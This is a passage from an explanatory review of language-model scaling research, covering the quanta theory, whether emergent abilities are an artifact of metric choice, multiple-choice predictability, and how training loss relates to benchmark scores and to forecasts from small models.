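The prediction is too low in every case. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds the same bias for training steps and proposes an alternative, the domino model, in which skills are learned one after another. With modern optimizers, the time to learn n skills in this model is proportional to n, and the exponents for steps and parameters are equal. This is closer to most published fits, although the paper does not present the domino model as a full description of scaling either.

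The original theory also treats parameters and data as separate limits on the number of skills a model can learn, but real models with more parameters learn more from each token. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the idea of quanta to derive a formula that combines the two limits, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much distinct text is available.

Mechanisms other than quanta can also produce a power law in the loss, so the power law alone is not evidence for quanta. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small Transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points, where each step goes to a randomly chosen neighbor. The data contained no power laws and no long list of skills ranging from common to rare, yet the loss fell as a power law in both parameters and data. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026)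 traces the power law to two statistical properties of language instead.

The theory also simplifies by treating skills as independent. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticizes it for leaving out how skills build on one another, and *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that models learn simple tasks before the tasks that combine them. A skill that is common in the training text could appear late because it depends on a rarer one. The theory also doesn't directly explain inverse scaling, since each new quantum can only lower the loss on the tokens that use it. Explaining Memo Trap requires the further assumption that a skill that helps with ordinary text can lead a model to the wrong answer on an unusual question.

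Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast a new ability by estimating how often the ability would help predict the training text. This would require a list of skills and a way to count how often each is used. Their method for finding skills required so much computation that they applied it only to a model with 19 million parameters, and the groups of predictions it finds often do not correspond to skills a person would recognize.

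## How much of the unevenness comes from the scoring rule?

The scoring rule explains much of the unevenness on tasks where an answer counts only if every token is right. Steady improvement on these tasks can look like a new ability appearing suddenly, and partial credit often smooths the curve. Partial credit helps less on multiple-choice tests, where the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Some jumps remain even when the measure has no cutoff.

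### How exact match can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues, in reply to Wei, Tay and colleagues, that many reported cases of emergence come from the researcher's choice of metric and not from any sudden change in the models.

Their argument starts from a loss that falls smoothly as models grow. The probability that a model gives the right token is the exponential of minus the loss, so it rises smoothly too. Suppose a test asks for five-token answers, such as five-digit sums with one token per digit, and counts an answer as right only if all five tokens are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵.

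| Accuracy per token | Loss per token (nats) | Answers with all five tokens right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.1% | 3.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 33% | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 77% | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 95% | 0.05 |

For a five-token answer, raising the accuracy per token from 0.25 to 0.5 adds only 3 points to the exact-match score, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 30, so a graph of the score stays nearly flat and then climbs steeply. The number of wrong tokens, by contrast, falls in a straight line as accuracy per token rises. Longer answers make the exact-match curve bend more sharply. With 20 tokens, accuracies of 0.8, 0.95 and 0.99 per token give scores of 1%, 36% and 82%.

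Small test sets make the flat part look even flatter. A model in the top row of the table gets about one answer in 1,000 right, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test with 100 questions. Its developers might conclude that it can't do the task at all. Testing too few large models also makes the improvement look more like a jump.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge that errors are not really independent. For example, one missed carry can spoil several digits. When errors cluster like this, more answers are entirely right than p⁵ predicts, so the formula only roughly describes the shape of the curve.

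### Tests on language and vision models

The team tested the argument on the four GPT-3 models then available to outside users, which had 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. When the answers had four or five digits, exact-match scores showed the familiar sudden jump as model size increased. The team then scored the same answers by token edit distance, which counts the token additions, deletions and replacements needed to correct an answer. By this measure, the models improved gradually.

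Using more test questions also helped. Even the smallest model then scored above chance on exact match, and scores fell with answer length about as fast as the formula predicts. The results fit a smooth curve, but they come from only four models. The largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so the results don't show what happens between those two sizes.

A smooth curve can also be very steep. GPT-3's score on three-digit addition jumped from 8% to 80%. If that score is roughly the probability the model gives to the whole right answer, the loss on that answer fell from about 2.5 nats to 0.22, an elevenfold drop, while the predicted drop in the loss on ordinary text was about 18%. Correcting for exact-match scoring therefore removes the bend, but the loss on addition still falls far faster than the loss on text in general. A forecaster could not have used the general scaling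 law to predict how much faster.

The team also checked published results on BIG-bench. Of its 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed signs of emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92% appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. Both are very common, so they would account for many of the cases even if the choice of metric had no effect. Stronger evidence is that BIG-bench often scores the same task in several ways, and a jump under one metric rarely appeared under the others. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, some jumps should also appear by chance.

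The team could rescore only the LaMDA family, whose outputs BIG-bench had published. They chose tasks where LaMDA showed a jump in multiple-choice accuracy, and when they rescored those tasks with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gives each option and the ideal probability, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so a lower score is better.

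Finally, the team created jumps on purpose in vision models, where nobody had reported emergence:

- Networks that compress and rebuild photographs made steadily smaller errors as they grew. When the team instead counted how many photographs had an error below a fixed cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.
- Transformers that identify handwritten characters improved steadily on single characters, but appeared to jump when they had to get several in a row right.
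- Small image classifiers showed the same pattern when they had to read up to five handwritten digits without a mistake.

These experiments prove that a metric can turn smooth progress into a jump in scores, but not that this happened in any particular language model. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo likewise write that they do not claim language models "cannot display emergent abilities".

### Why multiple choice stays hard to predict

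Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict even when the answer is a single letter and the model doesn't have to get many tokens right at once. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) traces the difficulty through each step of how the scores are calculated.

The researchers tested five families of public models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on a dozen well-known multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how consistently a family's scores rose with training computation, on a scale where 1 means more computation always went with a better score. They repeated the measurement after each step in converting the model's raw output into accuracy. The table shows the results for ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions.

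| Quantity | How to get it | Questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the right option | Directly from the model | About 90% |
| Probability of the right option | Take the exponential | About 90% |
| Right option's share | Divide by the total probability of all the options | About 40% |
| Brier score | Compare all the shares with the ideal | About 40% |
| Accuracy | Count 1 if the right option has the largest share, otherwise 0 | Lower still |

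The log-probability in the top row is the negative of the task loss, which is the loss on a benchmark's correct answers only. Taking the exponential doesn't change which model does better, so the rank correlations stay the same. They drop sharply when the calculation includes the wrong options. Other benchmarks showed similar patterns, and the quantities came out in this order in at least 82% of the comparisons.

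To see what goes wrong, suppose a question has four options. A larger model gives the right option twice as much probability as a smaller model does, but it also gives much more to one of the wrong options. Both models give the other two options a probability of 0.005 each.

| | Smaller model | Larger model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 0.02 | 0.04 | Better |
| Loss on the right option (nats) | 3.91 | 3.22 | Better |
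| Probability of the strongest wrong option | 0.015 | 0.05 | Worse |
| Right option's share of the total | 44% | 40% | Worse |
| Brier score | 0.44 | 0.62 | Worse |
| Answer | Right | Wrong | Worse |

The larger model has a lower task loss but still gets the question wrong. The Brier score doesn't help, because it also depends on the probability the model gives to the wrong options. Switching to the Brier score removed LaMDA's jumps, but a smooth metric can still be hard to predict from compute.

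Such cases are plausible because the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together. A larger model may get better at recognizing what kind of phrase answers a question before it learns which phrase is correct. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found this positive relationship on several benchmarks, but among questions where the right option had the same probability, the probability of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude.

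The team argues that these fluctuations don't cancel out over thousands of questions, because accuracy depends on which option is ahead on each question. If a model moves probability from one wrong option to another, its score changes only if one of them was close to overtaking the right answer. The average probability of wrong options across a benchmark is therefore a weak predictor of how many questions the model gets right.

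The decline in the table somewhat overstates the problem for whole benchmarks. A score of 0 or 1 on a single question can't rise steadily with computation, so the last step would weaken the correlation even if the model improved smoothly. A benchmark's average score can be steadier than the scores on its individual questions. The study also analyzed known results and did not try to forecast new ones.

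As a possible fix, the team suggests fitting a separate trend for every option on every question and predicting when one option will overtake another. Given the scatter, they leave open whether such trends would hold for models other than those used to fit them.

### Thresholds in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) challenge the mirage argument more strongly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested a saved copy of each on 12 benchmarks after about every 43 billion tokens of training. They plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of size or computation, and the three models fell on nearly the same curve for each benchmark.

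On eight benchmarks, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and the GSM8K math word problems in English and in Chinese. Scores on these stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. The team also did 28 smaller training runs, none on more than 500 billion tokens, and scores on the same four benchmarks stayed close to chance in all of them.

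Du and colleagues then looked for the threshold using metrics that give partial credit. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability of the correct answer also stayed flat until about the same loss, then rose. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but they argue that this was not a gain in ability.

Their reason is that a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. On a four-option test where each letter is correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on A gets an average score of 1.5, while one that always gives each letter 25% gets 0.75. The lower score is better, but the improvement comes entirely from spreading the probability evenly. Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model can tell right answers from wrong ones, and the models did not score below 0.75 until they reached the threshold.

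Du and colleagues also use this argument to dispute the LaMDA result. They suspect that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo divided the Brier score by the number of options. If so, guessing would score between 0.16 and 0.25 on the four tasks, and only the largest LaMDA model did better than that. The smooth curves would then mostly show models improving from worse than chance towards chance, and the ability would still appear only in the largest model. The objection depends on their assumption about how the scores were calculated, but it shows why scores on a continuous metric need to be compared with chance, just as accuracy scores do.

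They also reject the loss on the correct option as a measure of multiple-choice ability, since the loss on wrong options may fall at the same time. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found the same problem, so the two sides of the debate agree on it.

The thresholds are good evidence that MMLU's flat stretch is not only a product of counting answers as right or wrong. The evidence for math problems is weaker, because the team scored GSM8K only by exact match, which can create an apparent threshold. All four thresholds lie strikingly close to 2.2, but they come from the same three training runs. The 2.2 figure also applies only to models with the same tokenizer and training text.

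The cause of the threshold is unclear. On MMLU, it may arise partly because models first have to learn to answer with a letter. But scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start, and Du and colleagues suggest that MMLU's questions are harder.

Du and colleagues also found that scores rose gradually once loss fell below the threshold, rather than jumping. But a forecaster who had only models with losses above 2.2 could not have predicted where the rise would begin. Du and colleagues warn that more scaling may not bring new thresholds.

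### Jumps that depend on the training run

Most scaling curves use one training run per model size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained many models of the same size that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the training data. On some tasks the runs split into two groups, one that had learned the skill and one that had not.

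In one experiment, researchers trained 200 small Transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The smallest models all failed. Some runs succeeded once models had at least three layers, or two attention heads in each layer, and the share of successful runs rose gradually as models grew further. A researcher with one run per size could see a sudden jump if a failed run at one size happened to be followed by a successful run at the next. With other seeds, the same task gave an almost straight line.

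Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact match had created the two groups. They replaced it with the loss on the worst token in each answer, which measures how close the model came to getting the whole answer right and has no cutoff. The runs still formed two groups.

They found something similar on MMLU. Because training large models 80 times would cost too much, they took a finished model with half a billion parameters, Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset its top layers to random values 80 times, and trained each copy on a mixture of news and MMLU questions:

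| Share of MMLU questions in the training text | Result across 80 copies |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most scored near 0%, because they did not give answers in the required format |
| 10% | One group stayed near 0%, and another scored 25% or more |
| Above 20% | All scored around chance or better |

The two groups of runs at the 10% mixture also appeared in the loss on MMLU answers. In a statistical test, the probability of such a split was less than 1 in 1,000 if there were only one group. The loss on the training text had a single smooth peak, so runs with almost identical training loss could differ sharply on the benchmark. With the same 10% mixture, a model three times as large learned the format in every run.

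The split on MMLU mostly reflects whether models learned to answer in the right form, since the better group scored only around chance or somewhat above it. Resetting the top of a finished model also differs from training a new one, and the other experiments used tiny models and artificial tasks. The results don't show how much luck affects the largest models, but they are a reason to forecast the probability that a model will learn a skill and its likely score if it does.

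Averaging over questions can hide changes too, even with a continuous metric. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) sorts the questions in six benchmarks by difficulty and scores them with a version of the Brier score. As models grew, results on hard questions got worse and then better, while results on easy ones improved, worsened and improved again. The opposite trends roughly canceled out at first, so the average stayed flat until models were improving on both kinds of question, when it rose sharply.

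### What a different metric repairs

A finer metric is most useful near the bottom of the scale, where exact-match scores can stay near zero whether or not a model is improving. Another finer measure is pass@k with many attempts per problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average will usually fail on a single try, but it has a 9.5% chance of solving it at least once in 100. This method works only where a program can check the answers, and generating so many answers takes a lot of compute.

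*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) uses this approach to study how pass@k scores change with scale. The number of attempts, k, affected how predictable the scores were. The paper compares predictions based on computation, on parameters and tokens, and on the probability that a model assigns to the benchmark's own reference solution. All three were about equally accurate, but the formula based on the reference solution had the most stable constants, which stabilized across nearly five orders of magnitude of computation. The reason it works so well is not obvious, since a problem may have a vast number of valid solutions besides the reference.

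Reviews of the debate mostly conclude that the metric explains some cases of emergence but not all. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) takes this position, as do Lourie, Cho and colleagues in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples, and inside models during training. The sudden learning of carrying that Kangaslahti and colleagues observed is one such case, because they measured it in the loss.

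A claim of emergence is therefore more convincing if it holds up under several changes to the test. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends using a continuous score, separating questions by difficulty, varying the prompts, removing the solved examples, and looking for changes inside the model that precede the visible jump.

Exact match can still be a reasonable metric, because users often need the whole answer to be right, and a program with one wrong line may be useless. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues acknowledge the argument that such strict metrics are often closest to real usefulness, so jumps in them matter. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei considers the objection that strict metrics give no credit for partly correct answers, and doesn't think it refutes emergence. A smoother metric can show that an ability is developing before a model gets whole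 answers right.

A forecaster who predicts the smooth metric still has to convert it into the score that users care about, and the conversion magnifies errors. Suppose each task takes 50 steps, all of which must be right, and the forecaster expects a model to get 98% of the steps right. If the model's mistakes are independent, it should complete 36% of the tasks. If it gets 97% of the steps right instead, it will complete only 22%, so an error of one point in the smooth metric becomes an error of 14 points in the score.

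## Can base models with the same loss differ on benchmarks?

Base models with the same loss can differ widely on benchmarks, mainly when they are trained on different text. When they are trained on the same text, architecture and size seem to matter much less, as long as the models are tested without fine-tuning (further training on a particular task). Fine-tuning can reveal differences that the loss did not show.

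### Different training text

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 6,000 saved copies of models, changing one ingredient of training at a time. Most of the models they trained themselves had about 420 million parameters. Some were Llama models, which are Transformers, and others were Mamba models, which process text by updating a running summary instead of looking back at every earlier token. They trained each model on FineWeb-Edu (web pages selected for educational content), C4, or a version of the Pile without copyrighted text.

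The table shows losses after about 8 billion tokens. General loss is averaged over five collections of text. Task loss is the loss on the correct answers only, averaged over five benchmarks, three of which have their own columns.

| Model | Training text | General loss | Task loss | ARC-Easy | MMLU | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 5.73 | 2.24 | 3.96 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 6.25 | 5.33 | 3.76 |
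| Llama | The Pile | 3.41 | 4.68 | 5.96 | 4.46 | 4.18 |
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 | 5.27 | 2.14 | 3.94 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 | 6.34 | 5.04 | 3.73 |
| Mamba | The Pile | 3.41 | 4.70 | 6.07 | 4.51 | 4.14 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same general loss, but their task losses differ by 0.74 nats. The Llama model trained on the Pile has a lower general loss than either, but its task loss is much higher than the FineWeb-Edu model's.

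Most of the 0.74-nat gap comes from MMLU. On the other four benchmarks the gap averages about 0.16 nats, and the C4 model does better on PIQA. Educational web pages probably resemble MMLU's exam questions more than PIQA's questions about household objects, so the choice of training text may matter most on benchmarks that resemble it.

Architecture made little difference to the average task loss for models trained on C4 or the Pile. But among models trained on FineWeb-Edu, Mamba's loss on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, was 0.46 nats lower than Llama's. This difference is almost as large as the one between the Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4. So these six models alone don't prove that training text always matters more than architecture.

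The stronger evidence comes from plotting task loss against general loss for all the saved copies. Changing the training text moved the whole curve a long way. Changing the architecture or the tokenizer moved it slightly, and changing the model size, input length or optimizer settings hardly moved it. But these curves show task loss, and benchmark scores may behave differently. On ARC-Challenge, the harder version of ARC-Easy, Mamba's task loss fell smoothly although its accuracy never rose above chance.

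### A formula relating two losses

The curves follow a formula from *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, in which Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024) predict a model's loss on one kind of text from its loss on another:

L₁ ≈ K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁|₀

L₀ is the model's loss on the kind of text it trained on, and E₀ is the irreducible loss for that text. L₁ is the same model's loss on other text, or on the correct answers of a benchmark. E₁|₀ is the value L₁ would have if the model learned its training text perfectly. K and κ are fitted constants.

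The exponent κ determines when the improvement in L₁ comes as training loss falls. Suppose K is 1 and a model's training loss is 1 nat above the floor. If κ is 2, lowering the training loss by half a nat lowers L₁ by 0.75 nats, and removing the other half lowers L₁ by only 0.25. If κ is 0.5, the first half-nat reduction lowers L₁ by 0.29 nats and the second by 0.71.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained 528 models on six datasets, some entirely code and some with almost none. When models trained on English text were tested on code, κ was above 1, so each further drop in English loss lowered code loss by less. On many benchmarks κ was below 1, so task loss fell faster as training loss approached its floor. The team suggests that these benchmarks depend on rare kinds of text, which models learn only when they are large or late in training. The fitted curves also predicted results well for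 models with 3.3 billion parameters, trained with about 20 times as much computation as any model in the fit.

Kaplan and colleagues found that losses on web pages, books and Wikipedia fell almost in parallel, which corresponds to κ near 1. The results for code show that this isn't true of every pair of texts. E₁|₀ was also often well above the loss a model could reach by training directly on the second text. So a model trained on English web pages might never become good at code, however low its loss on web pages.

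The proportions of the training data also affect benchmark scores. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models with the same architecture and the same sources of text, mixed in different proportions. With equal computation, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Public models with equal losses on text from the benchmarks also scored differently on MMLU and BBH.

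Ge and colleagues predicted benchmark scores much better when they gave some tokens more weight in the average loss. This supports the view that a plain average obscures the loss on the tokens that matter for a particular ability. But they fitted the weights to the scores of existing models, so a forecaster would need many benchmark results before the weighted loss became useful.

### When a lower task loss goes with worse translations

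Even a loss measured on the task itself can be misleading. In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) saved copies of 3-billion-parameter models during pretraining. They fine-tuned each copy to translate English into French, then measured its loss on reference translations and its BLEU score. BLEU measures how many short runs of words in the model's translation also appear in the reference.

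When the pretraining text was half English and half French, loss and BLEU both improved steadily with more pretraining. When it was all English, the loss kept falling along a power law, but BLEU rose only up to a point and then fluctuated or fell. A developer who looked only at the loss would have concluded that the additional English text was still helping.

This happened when the team fine-tuned on 42 million or 210 million tokens of translations. With 21 billion tokens, pretraining made little difference to the BLEU score.

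The loss measures how well a model predicts each word of the reference translation given the correct preceding words. For a BLEU score, the model writes the whole translation itself, so an early mistake can affect everything after it. This could explain why loss and BLEU don't always improve together. Isik and colleagues didn't establish the cause, but they ruled out BLEU's penalty for translations that are too short.

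It is also hard to tell in advance which training text will cause the problem. The team's alignment score depends on how much of the pretraining text is in each of the two languages in the translation task. English-only text scores 0.7 for English-to-French translation, but BLEU stopped improving reliably there. French-only and Romanian-only text both score 0 for English-to-German translation, but BLEU rose steadily with more pretraining.

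### Architecture and shape

Kaplan and colleagues found that a Transformer's shape has little effect on its loss. In *Scale Efficiently*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) confirmed this for pretraining, but found that shape had a large effect after fine-tuning. They used T5 models, which are Transformers trained to fill in missing stretches of text, and mainly varied the number of layers.

In one comparison, a model with 12 very wide layers predicted text better than a model with 32 narrower ones, but the 32-layer model scored higher on three benchmarks after fine-tuning. It scored 79.9 against 76.5 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks; 86.9 against 85.1 on GLUE, an older collection of the same kind; and 89.5 against 88.1 on SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension. In the same study, deeper and narrower models matched the fine-tuned results of a standard T5 model while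 using half as many parameters and training 40% faster.

Tay's team accepts that a very large model will nearly always beat a tiny one. But they argue that developers usually choose between models of similar size, where the model with slightly lower loss can do worse on benchmarks. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) later compared ten architectures in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* and found that the best one can also change with scale.

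These results seem to conflict with the finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that architecture and size hardly affect the relation between losses. But they measured task loss without fine-tuning, while Tay's team measured scores after fine-tuning. The two teams could both be right if a model's shape affects how well it adapts to a new task more than it affects what the model can do before fine-tuning.

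### Equal predictions, different internals

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) studied this possibility with artificial text in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They generated sentences from random grammars and other known processes, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train models to nearly that level. The models learned to predict masked words from the words on both sides.

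To test what the models had learned, the team trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on each model's internal numbers. For text from random grammars, the classifier had to identify hidden grammatical categories. On three kinds of artificial text, larger models gave results 6.9%, 4.5% and 2.0% better than smaller models with almost the same loss. Results also kept improving with further training after the loss had stopped falling.

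The team could also make the results worse without changing the loss much. They trained one model with an additional objective to make its internal numbers less useful to the classifier. They also tested a hypothetical look-up table whose internal numbers were the correct probabilities for the masked words.

| Model | Loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
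| Training with the additional objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table has the worst results despite having the lowest possible loss, so minimizing loss is not enough to make a model's internal numbers useful for other tasks.

Liu and colleagues explain the differences by flatness. A model is in a flat region if small changes to its parameters hardly raise its loss. The argument goes as follows:

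1. Many different settings of the parameters give the same lowest loss.
2. Text is never fully predictable, so each new batch keeps pushing the parameters around even after the loss has levelled off.
3. These random pushes gradually move the parameters towards flatter regions.
4. A large model can reproduce anything a smaller one does, so it has at least as flat a region available to it.

They measured flatness by the trace of the Hessian, which adds up how sharply the loss curves in every direction. On a third grammar task, the trace was 8.0 for the ordinary model and 19.3 for the one trained with the additional objective, and the ordinary model was 5.5 points more accurate. They proved the third step for an idealized form of training, but proved that flatness leads to better results on a new task only for a toy language of matching brackets. Elsewhere, the evidence that flatness improves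 results is a correlation.

The effect may matter less for base models tested directly. Two models that assign identical probabilities to every token in a test get the same score on it, even if their internal representations differ. Liu and colleagues found differences because their classifier used those representations. Real models don't assign identical probabilities, though, and two models with the same average loss can make different mistakes.

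### More pretraining can make fine-tuning harder

Fine-tuning can also reverse the order of two models. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared saved copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens did better than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion on every benchmark tested.

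After Springer and colleagues fine-tuned both copies to follow instructions, the one with more pretraining did worse. It scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, which tests instruction following, and about 2% lower on standard benchmarks such as ARC. It did about as well as a copy trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens. The team calls this "catastrophic overtraining".

The saved copies also had different learning rates when they were saved, so the team ran a more controlled experiment. They trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and let the learning rate fall to zero in every run. They then added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise damaged models more if they had trained for longer.

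At first, additional pretraining improves a model faster than it makes the model fragile. Later the damage grows faster than the improvement, so the loss after adding noise falls and then rises. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. A lower rate does less damage but also limits how much the model can learn from fine-tuning.

The drop in OLMo-1B appeared beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter, which is more than a hundred times the Chinchilla ratio. The team saw no drop in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or only about 430 per parameter. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter, so heavily overtrained commercial models are not far from the range where OLMo-1B got worse. It is not known whether the ratio of tokens to parameters or the total number of tokens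 matters more.

Springer's explanation is hard to reconcile with Liu's. A model in a flat region should withstand noise well, so Liu and colleagues in effect found that longer training makes models less sensitive to noise, while Springer and colleagues found that it makes them more sensitive. Longer training evidently has different effects in different settings. Liu's models had almost reached the lowest possible loss on simple artificial text, while Springer's were still improving on real web pages.

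### A test on molecules

Chemists train similar models on molecules written as strings of symbols, then fine-tune them to predict properties such as whether a compound acts against HIV. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained such models with up to 204 million parameters and tested them on 36 tasks. The loss fell steadily, including on the molecules used in the tests, as parameters, data or computation increased.

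Property predictions improved less reliably. Larger models usually did better. Increasing the training text from 0.7 billion to 2.7 billion tokens improved most results, but increasing it further to 5.3 billion helped little or made them worse.

Sagawa and Kojima also followed one model through four passes over 42.4 billion tokens. Results after fine-tuning soon levelled off, and results from linear probes tended to get worse. On 26 of the 36 tasks, a lower loss was associated with a worse probe result. Flatness, measured the way Liu and colleagues measured it, didn't predict the results either.

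The model in that experiment had only 4.9 million parameters, so even one pass gave it about 8,700 tokens per parameter, far more than is usual for language models. Molecular strings also follow much simpler rules than ordinary text, and a model can get better at predicting the next symbol without learning more chemistry. The study clearly shows that lower loss does not always help, but it provides little evidence about how often lower loss fails to help with ordinary text.

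### How good a guide is loss across public models?

Across public base models, a lower loss usually goes with better scores. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested 31 models from different developers on 12 benchmarks. They measured loss in bits per character, which is similar to bits per byte. A model with a lower loss can compress the text into fewer bits.

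Average scores rose almost in a straight line as the loss fell. The correlation was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect line, and scores typically differed from the line by 3.1 points. If those differences are independent, two models with the same loss would typically differ by about 4 points. This is small compared with the gap between a weak model and a strong one, but it could decide which of two similar models someone chooses.

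These models had different training data, but the result doesn't contradict Mayilvahanan and colleagues, mainly because Huang and colleagues measured loss on text related to the ability being tested. They compared coding scores with the loss on GitHub code, and mathematics scores with the loss on mathematics papers. A model trained on a lot of code has a lower loss on GitHub code as well as higher coding scores. The correlation was much weaker when they compared mathematics scores with the loss on web pages, or knowledge scores with the loss on code.

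Alibaba's Qwen models still scored much higher in mathematics than their loss predicted. Huang and colleagues left them out of the mathematics fit because the models had probably seen benchmark questions during training. They also cite a DeepSeek experiment in which adding multiple-choice questions to the training text raised scores on tests such as MMLU by more than 10 points but left TriviaQA scores unchanged. Practice with a test's format can raise scores without a matching improvement in general knowledge.

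The format can also hide ability. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) found no clear relation between loss on code and the scores of several newer coding models. Some models often failed to give an answer that the testers could extract. The team trained each model briefly on 4,995 examples in the right format, using code of a kind the models had already seen. On one benchmark, this cut StarCoder2-3B's empty answers from 136 to 1.

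With this preparation and a wider set of tasks, loss again predicted scores well, but the relation was curved. The logarithm of the score rose in a straight line as the loss fell, with a correlation of −0.956, so equal drops in loss multiplied the score by about the same factor. Xuyang and colleagues think the earlier straight line was one end of this curve.

Loss on general text predicts benchmark scores much less well once models have had different post-training. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, compared 18 reasoning models from six families on difficult benchmarks. Ranking the models by their loss on web pages gave an average rank correlation of only 0.36 with their scores. The weak correlation may be due partly to a mismatch between web pages and competition problems, and partly to the post-training.

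### When equal loss implies similar scores

Equal loss is a good reason to expect similar benchmark scores if all of the following hold:

- The models learned from the same mixture of text.
- The loss comes from the same held-out text, converted to bits per byte if the tokenizers differ.
- The developers used ordinary training methods and did not overtrain one model far more than the other.
- The testers use the same prompts and scoring rules, and do not fine-tune the models first.

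Lourie and colleagues call the link between equal loss and equal ability the "perplexity-capability correspondence", and their main condition for it is fixed training data. They use it to decide which model designs are worth scaling up, but they assume it holds and do not test it across the full range of abilities. The direct evidence is narrower than this assumption. Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed the correspondence mostly for the task losses of small models. Du and colleagues showed it for actual scores and larger models, but with only one mixture of text.

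There are known exceptions even with the same data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that some public models did not fit the expected curve, possibly because they used the same parameters to read tokens and to predict them. They also cite work showing that gradually adding layers during training changed how loss related to accuracy. Zhao and colleagues found that a different random seed alone can give two runs with almost the same training loss different benchmark scores.

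The condition on training text is the hardest to meet, because developers keep changing their data mixtures. Adding more mathematics or educational text can raise some benchmark scores without changing the loss on general text. The old curve relating loss to scores will then mispredict the new model's scores.

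## Can a large model's scores be forecast from small models?

Small models can usefully forecast a large model's scores on some benchmarks but not others. In one well-documented test, researchers trained small models with about 1% of the computation used to train two large models, then used them to predict the large models' scores on eight benchmarks. The predictions were within about 2 points on four benchmarks but off by 8 to 11 points on two others. Averages over many benchmarks are easier to predict than scores on single benchmarks.

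### How a two-stage forecast works

The usual method is a two-stage forecast, which predicts a loss from N and D and then a score from that loss:

1. Train a set of small models with the same recipe as the planned large one, varying the number of parameters and tokens.
2. Measure each model's loss and its benchmark score. The loss can be the loss on general text or the task loss, which covers only the benchmark's correct answers.
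3. Fit a formula that gives the loss from N and D, usually the Chinchilla formula, E + A/N^α + B/D^β.
4. Fit a curve that gives the accuracy from the loss.
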